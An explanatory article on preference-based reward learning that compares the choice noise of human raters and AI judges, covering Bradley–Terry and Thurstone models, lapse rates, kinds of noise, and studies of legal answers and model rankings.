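# Do AI judges choose between answers with the same noise as human raters?

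## Pairwise comparisons, quality gaps and the noise in choices

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A training method converts many thousands of these picks into a reward, a number for how good an answer is. The rater was always a person at first, but is now often an AI judge, a language model that picks the better answer or scores both.

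People make these choices noisily. When two answers are about equally good, a person's pick is close to a coin flip, and picks become more reliable as the difference in quality, or quality gap, grows. Reward learning depends on this pattern because a single pick shows only which answer the rater preferred, so the size of the gap has to be inferred from how often one answer wins. If AI judges' picks follow a different pattern from people's, the same training method will infer different gap sizes, even where people and judges agree on which answer usually wins. It therefore matters whether AI judges are noisy in the same way as people, and "noisy" can mean several different things.

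### From a vote to a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked with simulated robots and Atari games rather than text. Contractors watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marked the one they preferred, taking three to five seconds per pair on average. They could also call the clips equally good, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people found comparisons easier to give in some domains, and they were just as useful for learning.

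Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the version that developers use for language models. They take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number, the score, for a question together with an answer. This network is the reward model. For each comparison it scores both answers, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the difference between the scores into a predicted probability that the rater picks the first one. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

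loss = −ln σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer)

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.11 when the chosen answer is already 2.2 points ahead, and 2.30 when it is 2.2 points behind. Each vote therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's, by a lot if the network had the order backwards and by very little if the chosen answer was already well ahead.

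Votes for the less popular answer keep the two scores from drifting apart indefinitely. If one answer wins 75% of the votes, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is exactly 75%, which means a score difference of ln 3, or about 1.10. A 90% share corresponds to a difference of 2.20 and a 99% share to 4.60. A unanimous vote corresponds to no finite difference.

In most of the experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), a program supplied the votes and always preferred the clip with the higher game score. With such votes, a reward of 10 against 11 produces the same label as 10 against 100, and the network can learn the difference only if its training data happens to include other pairs that link the values in between.

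A hard label records only the winner, while a soft label records a probability of winning, such as 75% for the first answer. The loss can take either kind because it weights the two possible outcomes by the label. Christiano and colleagues used a simple soft label when they entered a tie as 50/50. Over many votes on one pair, hard labels that split 75 to 25 lead to the same scores as a single soft label of 0.75.

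Almost nobody collects many votes on one pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that in language-model training a given answer is typically compared with one other answer, once. The network has to pool votes across pairs with similar features, so the "frequency" it learns from combines a single rater's inconsistency with differences between raters and between pairs.

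### Why AI judges came to supply the votes

The main reason to use AI judges instead of human raters is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a comparison by an AI judge costs less than one cent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) cites the cost of human comparisons as a reason to look for methods that need fewer of them.

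According to Lambert, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI-made data in this kind of training. A language model received written principles and two answers, marked A and B, and chose the answer that was better and closer to the principles. With early models, the developers could compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next word, which gave them a soft label without an extra step. Judges now more commonly write out their reasoning before they choose. Lambert says that judging became reliable with GPT-4-class models.

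Lambert reports that academic studies find AI preference labels do about as well as human ones, yet the leading labs still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. As a rule of thumb, he describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data as "low-noise and high-bias". This is plausible, but it is a practitioner's summary rather than a measurement, and Lambert doesn't specify which kind of noise he means.

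### Thurstone, Bradley–Terry and the source of the randomness

In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used how often people choose one item over another to estimate the distance between the two. He wanted a scale for qualities that no instrument measures, such as the excellence of handwriting. He observed that a person who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict, and he explained this by fluctuations in perceived excellence. In his account, each specimen has a typical value, but on any one occasion the observer perceives something a little above or below it, with a normal (bell-shaped) spread, and picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment.

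Write q₁ and q₂ for the typical values, v₁ and v₂ for the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and r for the correlation between them. Then

P(1 beats 2) = Φ((q₁ − q₂) / √(v₁² + v₂² − 2·r·v₁·v₂))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The correlation matters because an observer in a generous mood sees both specimens as better than usual, and a fluctuation that lifts both cancels out of the comparison. In Thurstone's simplest case, which he numbered Case V, r is zero and all the spreads are equal.

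The Bradley–Terry model leads to nearly the same curve from a different starting point. Each item has a positive strength, and item 1 beats item 2 with probability strength₁/(strength₁ + strength₂). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If a score is the logarithm of a strength, the log-odds of a win equal the difference between the two scores. The reward-model loss uses the same formula. The formula that connects score differences with probabilities, which statisticians call the link function, is logistic for Bradley–Terry and normal for Thurstone.

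Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B at three to one (75%) and B beats C at three to one, the model predicts that A beats C at nine to one, or 90%. Thurstone's Case V predicts 91% for the same chain, which helps explain why the two models usually fit data about equally well, as Hamilton and colleagues note. Their predictions differ much only for lopsided pairs. Over four such steps, Bradley–Terry predicts an upset about once in 82 comparisons, while Case V predicts one in roughly 290. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe Bradley–Terry as the standard assumption in this kind of training and use it to generate the simulated votes in their experiments.

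Neither formula specifies the source of the randomness. Thurstone first attributed it to a single observer, then extended the law to a group in which each person judges each pair once. He noted that this extension requires an additional assumption, which fails if some members of the group have a fixed liking or dislike for certain features of the specimens and others do not.

Sun and colleagues derive the same formulas from perfectly consistent annotators. Every answer has a fixed true value, every annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator always picks the answer with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator the developer draws from the population. If the difference between an annotator's biases on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry model; a normal distribution gives Thurstone's model. They add that one can equally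 well keep the scores fixed and make the comparison itself random.

Randomness in choices can come from drawing different annotators or from fluctuations in each annotator's perception. A crowd contains both, so for people the distinction is mostly a matter of interpretation. It matters in practice when a single AI judge replaces the crowd. If the randomness came from drawing different annotators, the judge should pick the same answer in a given pair every time. If it came from fluctuating perception, the noise that remains depends on how much the judge's own verdicts vary on the same pair.

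### A general choice curve

The Bradley–Terry formula is too rigid to describe real raters, who have habits that it leaves out. A more general choice curve (the probability of a pick as a function of the quality gap) is

P(first answer wins) = λ/2 + (1 − λ)·σ(κ·d + b)

The quality gap d is the quality of the first answer minus that of the second, by some stated measure. The formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when κ = 1, b = 0 and λ = 0.

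The sensitivity, κ, sets how steeply the curve rises with the gap. At κ = 0 every choice is a coin flip, and as κ grows the curve approaches a step, with the better answer always winning. At a gap of 2.20, a rater with κ = 1 chooses the better answer 90% of the time, while a rater with κ = 0.5 chooses it 75% of the time. Halving κ takes the square root of the odds, so nine to one becomes three to one. Sun and colleagues treat κ as the annotator's ability. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) calls it the "rationality coefficient" of simulated raters, and the researchers tuned it until about 95% of the simulated responses agreed with the true reward.

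The position shift, b, moves the curve sideways according to which answer the rater sees first. With b = 0.41 and two equally good answers, the rater picks the first one 60% of the time. This has the same effect as adding b/κ to the first answer's quality.

The lapse rate, λ, is the share of choices that a rater makes at random however large the gap is. Half of those choices go to the better answer by chance, so a lapse rate of 10% keeps the curve between 5% and 95%.

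Christiano and colleagues built a lapse term into the first system of this kind, assuming a 10% chance that the person responds uniformly at random. They reasoned that people keep making some errors even when the difference between the options is extreme. Ibarz and colleagues wrote the same assumption as 0.9·P + 0.05, where P is the probability of a choice without lapses. The 10% does not seem to have come from data. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that Christiano and colleagues did not explain how they chose it, and includes a version in which the researchers fit the percentage of random responses to people's choices.

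Ibarz and colleagues report that their human annotators made mistakes at rates between 5% and 10%. Simulated errors at those rates had little effect on the trained agent in most games, but substantially harmed its performance in Montezuma's Revenge. The observed rates don't confirm the 10% assumption, because a mistake rate is different from a lapse rate. A lapse rate of 10% causes mistakes in only 5% of the easiest comparisons, while a mistake rate over all pairs also includes honest errors on close ones. On their own, mistake rates of 5 to 10% would fit any lapse rate from zero to 20%.

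The curve also simplifies by using one value of κ for all pairs. In another 1927 paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, Thurstone imagined three specimens that observers perceive less and less consistently. The spread of their perceptions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B equally often, yet the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B. Something similar presumably holds for answers, since some are harder to assess than others. For part of their analysis, Sun and colleagues assume only that the chance of a correct pick rises with the gap, from a half towards certainty, without specifying the shape of the curve.

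### Four things that go by the name of noise

In an invented example, five people compare two answers to the question of why the sky is blue. One is short and correct. The other is longer and friendlier but contains a small physics error. A physicist's mark is the standard for quality, and the physicist rates the short answer higher. Each person judges the pair ten times, with weeks in between so that they forget their earlier verdicts, and the order of the answers doesn't affect their choices. Each person also judges a control pair, the short answer and gibberish, twenty times.

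| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dev | Eli | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the short answer over the long one | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 20 of 50 |
| Picked the short answer over gibberish | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 95 of 100 |

Ana usually prefers the short answer, but she chose the other one two times out of ten. This is repeat noise, where the same rater judges the same pair under the same conditions and reaches a different verdict. Thurstone had this kind of noise in mind for his single observer. Asking Ana several times and taking her majority verdict removes most of it.

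Ana also once picked gibberish, which was probably a lapse, a slip of attention or of the mouse. Nobody could distinguish lapses from other repeat noise using the sky pair alone. The control pair makes this possible because its quality gap is so large that ordinary wavering should vanish, leaving only lapses. Five wrong picks in a hundred suggest a lapse rate of about 10%, since a rater who lapses picks at random and is right half the time.

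Raters also disagree with each other. Ana and Ben lean towards the short answer and the other three towards the long one, and they would presumably do so again next month. Asking Ana a hundred times doesn't reduce this disagreement. Recruiting more people gives a better estimate of how the population splits, but it doesn't remove the split.

If the five people's rates are exact and a developer takes one vote from one of them at random, the vote goes to the short answer with probability 0.4, so its variance is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. People contradicting themselves account for 0.156 of this, or roughly two thirds, and differences between people account for the other 0.084. A dataset with one vote per pair shows only the total, so it can't distinguish this group from one where two people always choose the short answer and three always choose the long one, which would also produce 40% but with no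 repeat noise.

Finally, the group as a whole prefers the answer that the physicist marked lower. This is shared bias, in which many raters depart from the yardstick in the same way. Adding a thousand people with the same taste for long and friendly answers would make the 60% more precise but would not remove the bias. Ibarz and colleagues found a real case in Montezuma's Revenge, where the human feedback penalized clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not, and the trained agent became passive.

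The annotators in that case may not have been wrong, and may simply have wanted something other than a high score. A shared bias exists only relative to some standard. Thurstone wrote in *Three Psychophysical Laws*, also from 1927, that where no objective measure of the quality exists, the proportions in his law can only be proportions of similar judgments, not correct ones. Choices alone therefore cannot reveal a bias that all the raters share.

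These distinctions make it easier to test the rule of thumb that human data is noisy and AI data biased. "High-noise" human data probably combines repeat noise, lapses and disagreement, and AI judges could differ from people on each of these separately. Some of the contrast may also arise because the same preference counts as noise in a group of raters but as bias in a single judge. If a developer replaces the five people with one model that has similar preferences to Eli's, disagreement disappears from the dataset, but Eli's preference for the long answer, previously one opinion among five, now biases every label.

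### Why choices alone cannot show who is noisier

Suppose that on some pair a crowd picks the better answer 75% of the time and an AI judge picks it 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry fit, which fixes the sensitivity κ at 1, assigns the pair a quality gap d of 1.10 from the crowd's votes and 2.20 from the judge's. The judge may be twice as sensitive to the same gap, and so less noisy, or it may be exactly as noisy as the crowd and rate the better answer as better by twice as much. The choice probability depends only on the product κ·d, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged, and collecting more votes would not distinguish the two explanations.

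Researchers handle this scale problem by convention. In Case V, Thurstone made the rater's spread the unit of measurement, so a gap of 1 is as large as the typical fluctuation. Sun and colleagues remark that the constants describing the noise can be absorbed into the quality values. Ibarz and colleagues call the scale of their learned reward arbitrary and periodically rescale it to a standard deviation of 0.05. They found that value by trial because the later stage of training is very sensitive to it. The zero point is arbitrary too, as Lambert notes, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. An arbitrary scale, unlike an arbitrary zero point, makes it hard to compare two raters.

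The same coupling affects simpler measures such as the share of correct labels. Sun and colleagues calculate that when the quality of answers to a question is normally distributed, the expected share depends only on the rater's sensitivity multiplied by the spread in quality. The share is 67.5% when that product is 1 and 77.8% when it is 2. The increase could come from a more sensitive rater or a more varied set of answers, so an AI judge that scores 78% on one dataset is not necessarily a better rater than people who score 68% on another.

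A single rater's choices determine the order of the answers and, if the curve has the assumed shape, the ratios between quality gaps. For example, the gap in a pair where the rater picks the better answer 90% of the time is twice the gap in a pair where the rater does so 75% of the time. To compare raters with each other, though, d has to be measured independently of their choices and be the same for each rater. It could be based on the number of errors a researcher has planted in each answer, an exam mark, or scores fitted to the votes of a large separate panel. It is then meaningful to say that the judge's κ is twice the crowd's on that measure.

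Even with a common yardstick, κ alone does not measure a rater's inconsistency. Suppose a judge always gives the same verdict on a given pair, but its assessment of the quality gap differs from the yardstick by an amount that varies from pair to pair. If those differences follow a standard logistic distribution, the judge's choices, plotted against d, trace the ordinary Bradley–Terry curve with κ = 1. This is the same derivation as for consistent annotators, except that the variation is across pairs instead of people. A person whose perception fluctuates from one occasion to the next can produce the identical curve. So a shallow curve may come from inconsistency or from a stable difference in taste, and telling them apart requires showing the rater the same pair again.

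## How human choices change with the quality gap

The quality gap is hard to measure independently. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *JudgmentBench* (2026) that every method of assessing quality is itself a definition of quality, so none can serve as a neutral standard for the others. The shape of the human curve therefore depends partly on which measure the researcher picks.

### Choosing a yardstick

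One way to measure the quality gap between two answers is to have people rate each one separately, say from 1 to 5, and take the difference. But ratings reflect the same tastes as choices. If people overrate long answers, they will do so both when rating and when choosing, and the curve will look steep even if neither the ratings nor the choices have much to do with quality. The overlap is greatest when the same person rates and chooses in one sitting.

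A researcher can also fit strengths to a large number of human votes, but fitting requires a link function. If that function is logistic, the votes will lie close to a logistic curve with a sensitivity of 1, because the fitting process chooses strengths that bring them close to it. Only votes left out of the fit can test whether the curve has the right shape. Fitting also requires answers that have each been compared with several others. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that two sets of comparisons can share a scale only if they have at least one item in common, and in language-model training each answer is usually compared with just one other.

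Researchers can vary quality without asking anyone to rate the answers by planting errors or instructing a model to write a weaker answer. They then know which answer is meant to be better, but not by how much. For example, the step from "good" to "excellent" may not equal the step from "intermediate" to "good". The resulting curve measures sensitivity to whatever the instruction changed, which may be length or style as much as quality.

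Checkable correctness, such as a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, is the most independent measure of quality. But it is usually all-or-nothing, so it gives one size of gap instead of a range, and only some questions have answers that can be checked this way. Yang and colleagues considered a similar measure for law, which of two briefs won its case, but decided against it because a strong brief can lose on bad facts.

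### How an unreliable yardstick flattens the curve

Suppose a yardstick gives the correct size of every gap but ranks the wrong answer higher in a fifth of the pairs. At a gap of 2.20, a rater with κ = 1 picks the truly better answer 90% of the time. Measured against this yardstick, the rater appears to be right only 74% of the time (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%).

| Quality gap | Rater with κ = 1, exact yardstick | Same rater, faulty yardstick | Perfect rater, faulty yardstick |
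|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| 2.20 | 90% | 74% | 80% |
| 4.60 | 99% | 79% | 80% |

The first rater never lapses, but a lapse rate of 40% would produce exactly the same figures. The faulty measure also makes the two raters look much more alike than they are. From the middle row alone, a researcher would estimate κ at 0.48 for the first rater and 0.63 for the perfect one, whose real κ is infinite.

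Real yardsticks presumably err more on close pairs, which makes the rater seem less sensitive rather than prone to lapses. Suppose the true gaps, the measurement errors and the rater's own fluctuations are all normal with a standard deviation of 1. Pairs with a measured gap of 2 then have a true gap of only 1 on average, because large measured gaps are often partly measurement error. The rater is right on only 79% of these pairs, compared with 98% of pairs whose true gap is 2. The resulting curve is flatter but still normal in shape, so its shape doesn't reveal the measurement error.

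All of this assumes that errors in the quality measure are unrelated to the rater's errors. Shared errors have the opposite effect and make the rater look less noisy. A quality measure based on human ratings will therefore tend to favour human raters over AI judges, to the extent that people share tastes the judges lack.

### Ratings and choices from the same annotators

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both ratings and choices for the same answers to compare reward models trained on each. Annotators first scored two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then chose one of six verdicts, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid. Three to five people usually judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three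 most similar verdicts and rounded the result, so when annotators disagreed, the overall verdict could be zero, favoring neither answer.

The overall verdict correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The ratings differed by 3 or 4 points in 93.4% of strong preferences, and by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences. So people's preferences clearly get stronger as the quality gap grows, at least when the gap is measured by their own ratings.

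The 0.90 correlation overstates how orderly the raw choices are. The annotators chose just after writing down their ratings, and few people would prefer an answer they had just rated 2 to one they had rated 4. The researchers also discarded the most divergent verdicts, and dropped a further tenth of the pairs because even the three most similar verdicts were too far apart. This filtering is sensible for a training set, but it removes the noise that a choice curve is supposed to show. The correlation also relates the gap to the average strength of preference, not to how often each answer wins.

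In 45.5% of the equally rated pairs, the annotators still consistently preferred one of the answers. A five-point scale is coarse, and two answers that both earn a 3 can differ noticeably. A plot of the first answer's win rate against the rating difference would pass near 50% at zero, but largely because it averages pairs with opposite winners. The 50% would not mean that people were choosing at random.

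The annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, a difference of 5.1 points. Wang and colleagues call this a small position bias and suggest that the answer read last may leave a stronger impression. They also mention that stronger models may have written more of the second answers. The ratings make the explanation based on model strength at least as likely, because the second answer received the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs and the first in 33.9%, a difference of 5.4 points. An uneven mix of models would produce both differences. The position effect may therefore be well below 5.1 points, and measuring it would require showing the same pairs in both orders.

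### Asking what an improvement is worth

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) asked people directly how large the gap was, in money. Five labelers read pairs of answers from an Anthropic preference dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between models. They picked the better answer and stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the data, they instead priced each improvement relative to a reference improvement. The researchers divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation so that people who tended to name large sums would not have more influence on the results. They collected more than 25,000 judgments, and the labelers reported that stating an amount added only 6–10% to the time per pair.

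The researchers then trained one language model on the choices, with the logistic loss, and another on the amounts, by least squares. Both used forms of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself and calculates the reward from the probabilities the model gives to answers. On pairs held back from training, the model trained on amounts predicted the amounts with 55.92% less squared error than the model trained on choices.

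This is good evidence that the amounts contain a signal, but weak evidence against the logistic curve. A model trained on amounts should predict them better than one trained only on choices. More importantly, each training pair had one vote from one labeler, so the model trained on choices had no data on how often either answer in a given pair would be chosen. It might well have predicted the amounts badly even if Bradley–Terry described every labeler exactly.

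Whitfill and Slocum also plot the amounts for the whole dataset and find that they are more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails. They take this as a violation of the Bradley–Terry model, but this doesn't follow. The model's logistic distribution describes how the perceived gap in a single pair varies from vote to vote. The plot combines that variation with real differences between pairs, which the model doesn't restrict. With the same choice curve, the plot would be narrow for a dataset of near-ties and wide for one full of failed answers.

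The conceptual argument is stronger. In one pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In another, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Almost everyone picks the better answer in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns the same gap to both, although the second improvement matters far more.

Part of the problem is saturation. A hundred unanimous votes are too few to tell whether a pair splits 99.9% to 0.1% or 99.99% to 0.01%, yet under the model the gap is 6.9 in the first case and 9.2 in the second. More votes would fix that in principle, but they would not help if the frequency reflects how easy a difference is to see instead of how much it matters. κ is high for a pair that differs by a spelling error, which is trivial but obvious, and low for one that differs by a medical error, which a lay rater may overlook.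 The frequencies could even rank fixing the spelling error as the larger improvement. Thurstone's three specimens of unequal consistency are an earlier example, with equal frequencies for unequal gaps.

The argument therefore holds wherever κ varies between pairs, but the dataset can't be used to tell how often that happens, because no pair in the training data has both an amount and a vote frequency. The paper's examples suggest that vote frequencies carry some information about value. In the pair with a high amount (6.34), one response is a full answer about data structures and the other is a spreadsheet error message. In the pair with a low amount (0.13), both responses explain "nuclear family" adequately. People would presumably be close to unanimous on the first pair and split on the second.

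One of their experiments comes closer to a real test. Labelers gave choices and amounts for three questions on which two models differed, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for training on the choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the amounts led to a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 44 cases, and the choices did so in 16. Counting wins lost something that people cared about, but the experiment again compared the amounts with single votes, not with frequencies.

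### Legal answers written at three levels

Yang and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of answers to 30 tasks from BigLaw Bench, a collection of realistic assignments compiled by the legal AI company Harvey, such as drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers to each task. The instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, all to "excellent" for one answer, all to "good" for another and all to "intermediate" for the third. Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. On some tasks, a lawyer compared the three answers in pairs, with no ties allowed. On others, the lawyer scored each answer against a rubric, a checklist of points that legal experts had written for that task.

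In a single comparison, the lawyers picked the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores ranked it higher only 54.2% of the time, with ties counted as half. Pooling all the judgments on a task widened the difference. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. With only three levels to rank, a correlation of 0.908 means that the pooled votes recovered the exact order in most tasks, even though each task had only 11 to 23 votes per pair of levels and each vote was right about two times in three. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics.

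The test may have been unfair to the rubrics. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are meant to capture those differences. It adds that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the first point. They repeated the experiment with mixed profiles, in which an answer might be excellent in precision but only good in nuance. Comparisons still did better than rubrics, but the only rater in that experiment was an AI judge.

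Their data also include two points on a human choice curve. In a subset of 300 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 64.2% of cases, and to the intermediate one in 74.4%. Their choices became more reliable as the gap grew, but even at the largest gap in the study they chose the worse answer about a quarter of the time.

The lawyers may have been responding partly to length, because the higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. For that subset, the researchers brought back 12 of the lawyers, kept the excellent answers and replaced the weaker ones with new versions that were longer than the excellent ones. The excellent answers' share of votes fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and the rewriting changed only length, the excellent answers would have received 57.0% of votes,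 the midpoint, against answers of equal length. On those assumptions, length accounted for about two thirds of their original advantage over a 50% share, although the uncertainty is large. In legal work, some of the extra length may reflect real quality, such as attention to edge cases.

The size of the length difference seems to have mattered little. In the original data, the lawyers picked the higher-level answer 64.0% of the time when the difference was smallest (up to 337 words) and 65.7% when it was largest (over 960 words). The choice curve is close to flat when plotted against word count, although it rises with the intended level.

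The results by experience suggest another weakness in using the levels to measure quality. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice picked the higher-level answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with at least 20 years. If the levels matched quality as experts see it, we would expect the senior lawyers to pick the higher-level answer more often. But the senior group had only seven lawyers, so the difference could be chance.

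Eight AI judges made the same comparisons, and all of them recovered the intended order more often by comparing answers than by using the rubrics. GPT-5.4 picked the higher-level answer 59.9% of the time, less often than the lawyers, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked it 89.0% of the time. A program that always picked the longer answer would have picked the higher-level one more often than any of the judges, so a high percentage doesn't prove good legal judgment. The Claude judges may also have had an advantage with answers that another Claude model wrote.

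The researchers had used GPT-5.4 to check the levels, and it preferred excellent to good answers in 69 of 100 trials and good to intermediate ones in 67. They rejected other ways of creating the levels, some of which gave agreement of up to 90%, so that the comparisons would not be too easy. The lawyers' 66.9% therefore depends on how difficult the researchers chose to make the comparisons as well as on the lawyers' sensitivity.

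### Whether the human curve is logistic

The legal study's two data points allow a rough test of the two formulas. If the three quality levels are equally spaced, a 64.2% preference at a gap of one level should rise to 76.3% at two levels under Bradley–Terry, or 76.7% under Thurstone's Case V. The lawyers' figure was 74.4%, with a standard error of at least three percentage points, so it fits both. Telling the formulas apart at this gap would take roughly 50,000 votes. Equal spacing is also doubtful, because good ranked above intermediate in 93% of tasks when votes were pooled, but excellent ranked above good in only 83%.

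People are no more decisive when choosing between other things. Cattelan reprints data from 303 economics students in Vienna who said where they would prefer to spend a semester abroad. Among those with a preference, 67% chose London over Paris and 74% chose Paris over Stockholm. The logistic curve predicts from these two figures that 85.6% would choose London over Stockholm, and the normal curve predicts 86.4%. The actual share was 88.0%, close to both predictions.

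Lapses make it hard to use lopsided pairs to tell the Bradley–Terry and Case V curves apart, even though such pairs ought to separate them better. A lapse rate of only 2% adds about one percentage point of upsets. That is roughly the whole difference between the two curves when the quality gap is four steps, each large enough for the better answer to win three times out of four. A researcher would therefore have to know the lapse rate very precisely to learn anything about the curve from the upsets.

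A curve with a different shape in the middle would be easier to detect and would do more harm. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) simulated raters whose curve is the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. When the shift is large, the curve stays near 50% for small gaps and then rises, as if raters noticed no difference until it passed a threshold. DPO worked well on simulated raters with a logistic curve and got worse as the shift grew.

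The human studies above could not have detected such a threshold. The five-point ratings are too coarse near zero, the money amounts come with only one vote per pair, and the smallest gap between the legal answers is a whole level. Statistical tools for detecting a threshold do exist. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a method that alternates between fitting strengths and fitting the rising curve that best matches the data, without assuming a formula for the curve. The method improved predictions of football, baseball and tennis results, but Yamasaki did not try it on votes between answers.

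There is good evidence that people choose more reliably as the quality gap grows. This also holds when they judge the same pair twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people who judged pairs again after three days kept 73.9% of their strong preferences and 58.6% of their slight ones. But none of these studies shows whether human choices follow a logistic curve or some other rising curve. The logistic is a convenient assumption about human raters that nobody has confirmed on this kind of data, so an AI judge whose choices depart from it may still match the human pattern.

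## How steeply AI judges' choices change with the quality gap

AI judges, like people, choose the better answer more reliably as the quality gap grows. To compare how steeply reliability rises for each, researchers need to measure the gap the same way for both. They often use the difference in ratings between the two models that wrote the answers, estimated from large numbers of human votes. These ratings measure each model's overall quality, but the stronger model sometimes writes the worse answer, so even a perfect rater would not pick the stronger model every time.

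### Early evidence from GPT-4 and from mathematics

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, compared GPT-4 with 58 human raters, mostly graduate students. Six models answered 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 and the raters judged the answers in pairs. Leaving out ties, how often GPT-4 agreed with a person rose with the difference between the two models' win rates, from 70% for the most evenly matched models to nearly 100% for the least evenly matched.

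Agreement between a judge and a person depends on the noise in both, so it doesn't measure the judge's sensitivity alone. If the person picks the better answer with probability p and the judge does so with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q). Agreement of 80% could come from two raters who are each right 89% of the time, or from a perfect judge and a person who is right 80% of the time. If agreement rises as the quality gap grows, at least one of the two is becoming more reliable, but we can't tell which from agreement alone.

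The rate at which two people agree helps to separate the judge's noise from the human raters' noise. On the first part of each question, two people agreed 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time. If all pairs were equally hard and errors were independent, people would be right about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 94%, where "right" means siding with the preference they share. The estimate for GPT-4 is probably too high, because the data exclude pairs on which its verdict changed with the order of the answers, and those were presumably close ones. Still, it was an early hint that a judge could be less noisy than a single human rater.

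*From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested AI judges on maths problems, where correctness doesn't depend on human opinion. Judges read two solutions to a problem and reported whether the first, the second, both or neither was correct. When exactly one solution was correct, judges' accuracy sometimes approached 100% if the correct one came from a much stronger model than the wrong one, but was often below 20% if it came from a much weaker model.

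In all these cases one solution is right and the other wrong, so the quality gap measured by correctness is the same. The judges must have been responding partly to something else that tends to accompany a model's general strength. The researchers suspect a convincing writing style, and they could predict 70–75% of the verdicts from simple linguistic features such as sequences of parts of speech. Selection probably explains some of the effect too, because a problem that a strong model gets wrong and a weak one gets right is likely to be misleading, and may mislead the judge as well. But if judges do give strong models too much credit, they will exaggerate the differences between models, which will look like high sensitivity.

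### Rankings close to the human one, with stretched distances

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, measured those distances directly. They took human votes on 55 models from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) and had eight AI judges each assess about 25,000 of the same answer pairs. A judge scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as factuality and clarity, and the researchers averaged the six differences. They repeated this with the answers in the opposite order and averaged the two results.

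They first reduced each result to a hard label of win, loss or tie, as is usual, then fitted one Bradley–Terry model to these labels and another to the human votes. They expressed both sets of scores as Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point gap corresponds to odds of ten to one.

The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human raters, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.98. They were much less accurate about the distances between models, with a mean error of 45.9 Elo points. All eight judges stretched the scale. On average, they rated the weakest quarter of models 61 points too low and the strongest quarter 40 points too high, which widened the gap between the two groups by about 100 points. A 100-point gap means the stronger model is expected to win 64% of the time, compared with 50% when there is no gap.

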